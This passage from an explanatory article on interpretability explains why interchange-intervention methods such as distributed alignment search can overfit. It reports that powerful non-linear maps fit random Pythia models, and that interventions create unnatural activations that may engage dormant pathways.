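They used distributed alignment search, which leaves the network unchanged and trains the map until interchanges in the new coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In the first task, a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons judged whether two pairs of objects are alike. They compared maps that select individual neurons, linear maps that can only rotate or reflect the activations, and non-linear maps built from small invertible neural networks.

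With linear maps, accuracy for two of the algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as if their intermediate values were no longer there in usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. More worryingly, the most powerful maps still reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which can't do the task, a choice between two answers.

Their second task used Pythia, a series of language models. A sentence introduces two people, one of whom later gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Only the two larger of the four models they tested learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of all four sizes perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task after about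 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training.

These scores are possible because even an untrained network's activations usually contain all the information in the input. A powerful map can itself compute the intermediate value and then find changes to the activations that produce the desired output.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But some networks do seem to encode information non-linearly, so a linear map could miss a real mechanism, while an unrestricted map finds mechanisms everywhere. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding. They lean towards expecting it in their language model, but say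 they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low, so the map had not learned a general rule about word order. But in other experiments the maps did work on unseen data, so this test doesn't catch every case. Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline. If the map scores as well there, the score isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

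### Activations that never occur naturally

An interchange gives u a value that it has on some input, but no input may produce that value together with the current values of the other units. After the swap on (1, 2, 3), u = 9, v = 6 and w = 3. On ordinary runs v always equals u + w, so this combination never occurs without an intervention.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly move activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps like this will produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the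 axes. They also measured three common intervention methods, and all three moved activations further from their natural distribution than ordinary variation would explain.

Such a state is harmless if the rest of the network doesn't use the part that is unusual. The two-step network never uses v, so a wrong value of v doesn't matter. But Grant and colleagues warn that unnatural states can also activate pathways that are otherwise dormant, which may even produce the output that the hypothesis predicts. For example, suppose we add a unit to the direct network that computes r = u + w − v, and make the output v + r. On all 1,000 inputs r is 0, so deleting the unit would never change an answer. When we set u to 9 on (1, 2, 3), r becomes 6 and the output becomes 12. The network now passes every interchange for S, but only because of this unit.

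According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and co-authors argued that explanations found through dormant pathways misrepresent the network's mechanism, while Wu and co-authors replied that such explanations can still help predict and control the network. For the network with r, the two-step hypothesis correctly predicts the effect of changing u, but it is misleading about which units produce the answer when nobody intervenes.

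Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty while training the alignment map, so that interventions stay closer to natural activations. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. But natural activations don't guarantee that the explanation is right. As we saw earlier, the original direct network passes the test in the coordinates u, v − u and w, although it never uses u. Setting u to 9 on (1, 2, 3) in these coordinates produces the same state as running the network on (4, 5, 3), so the activations are natural.
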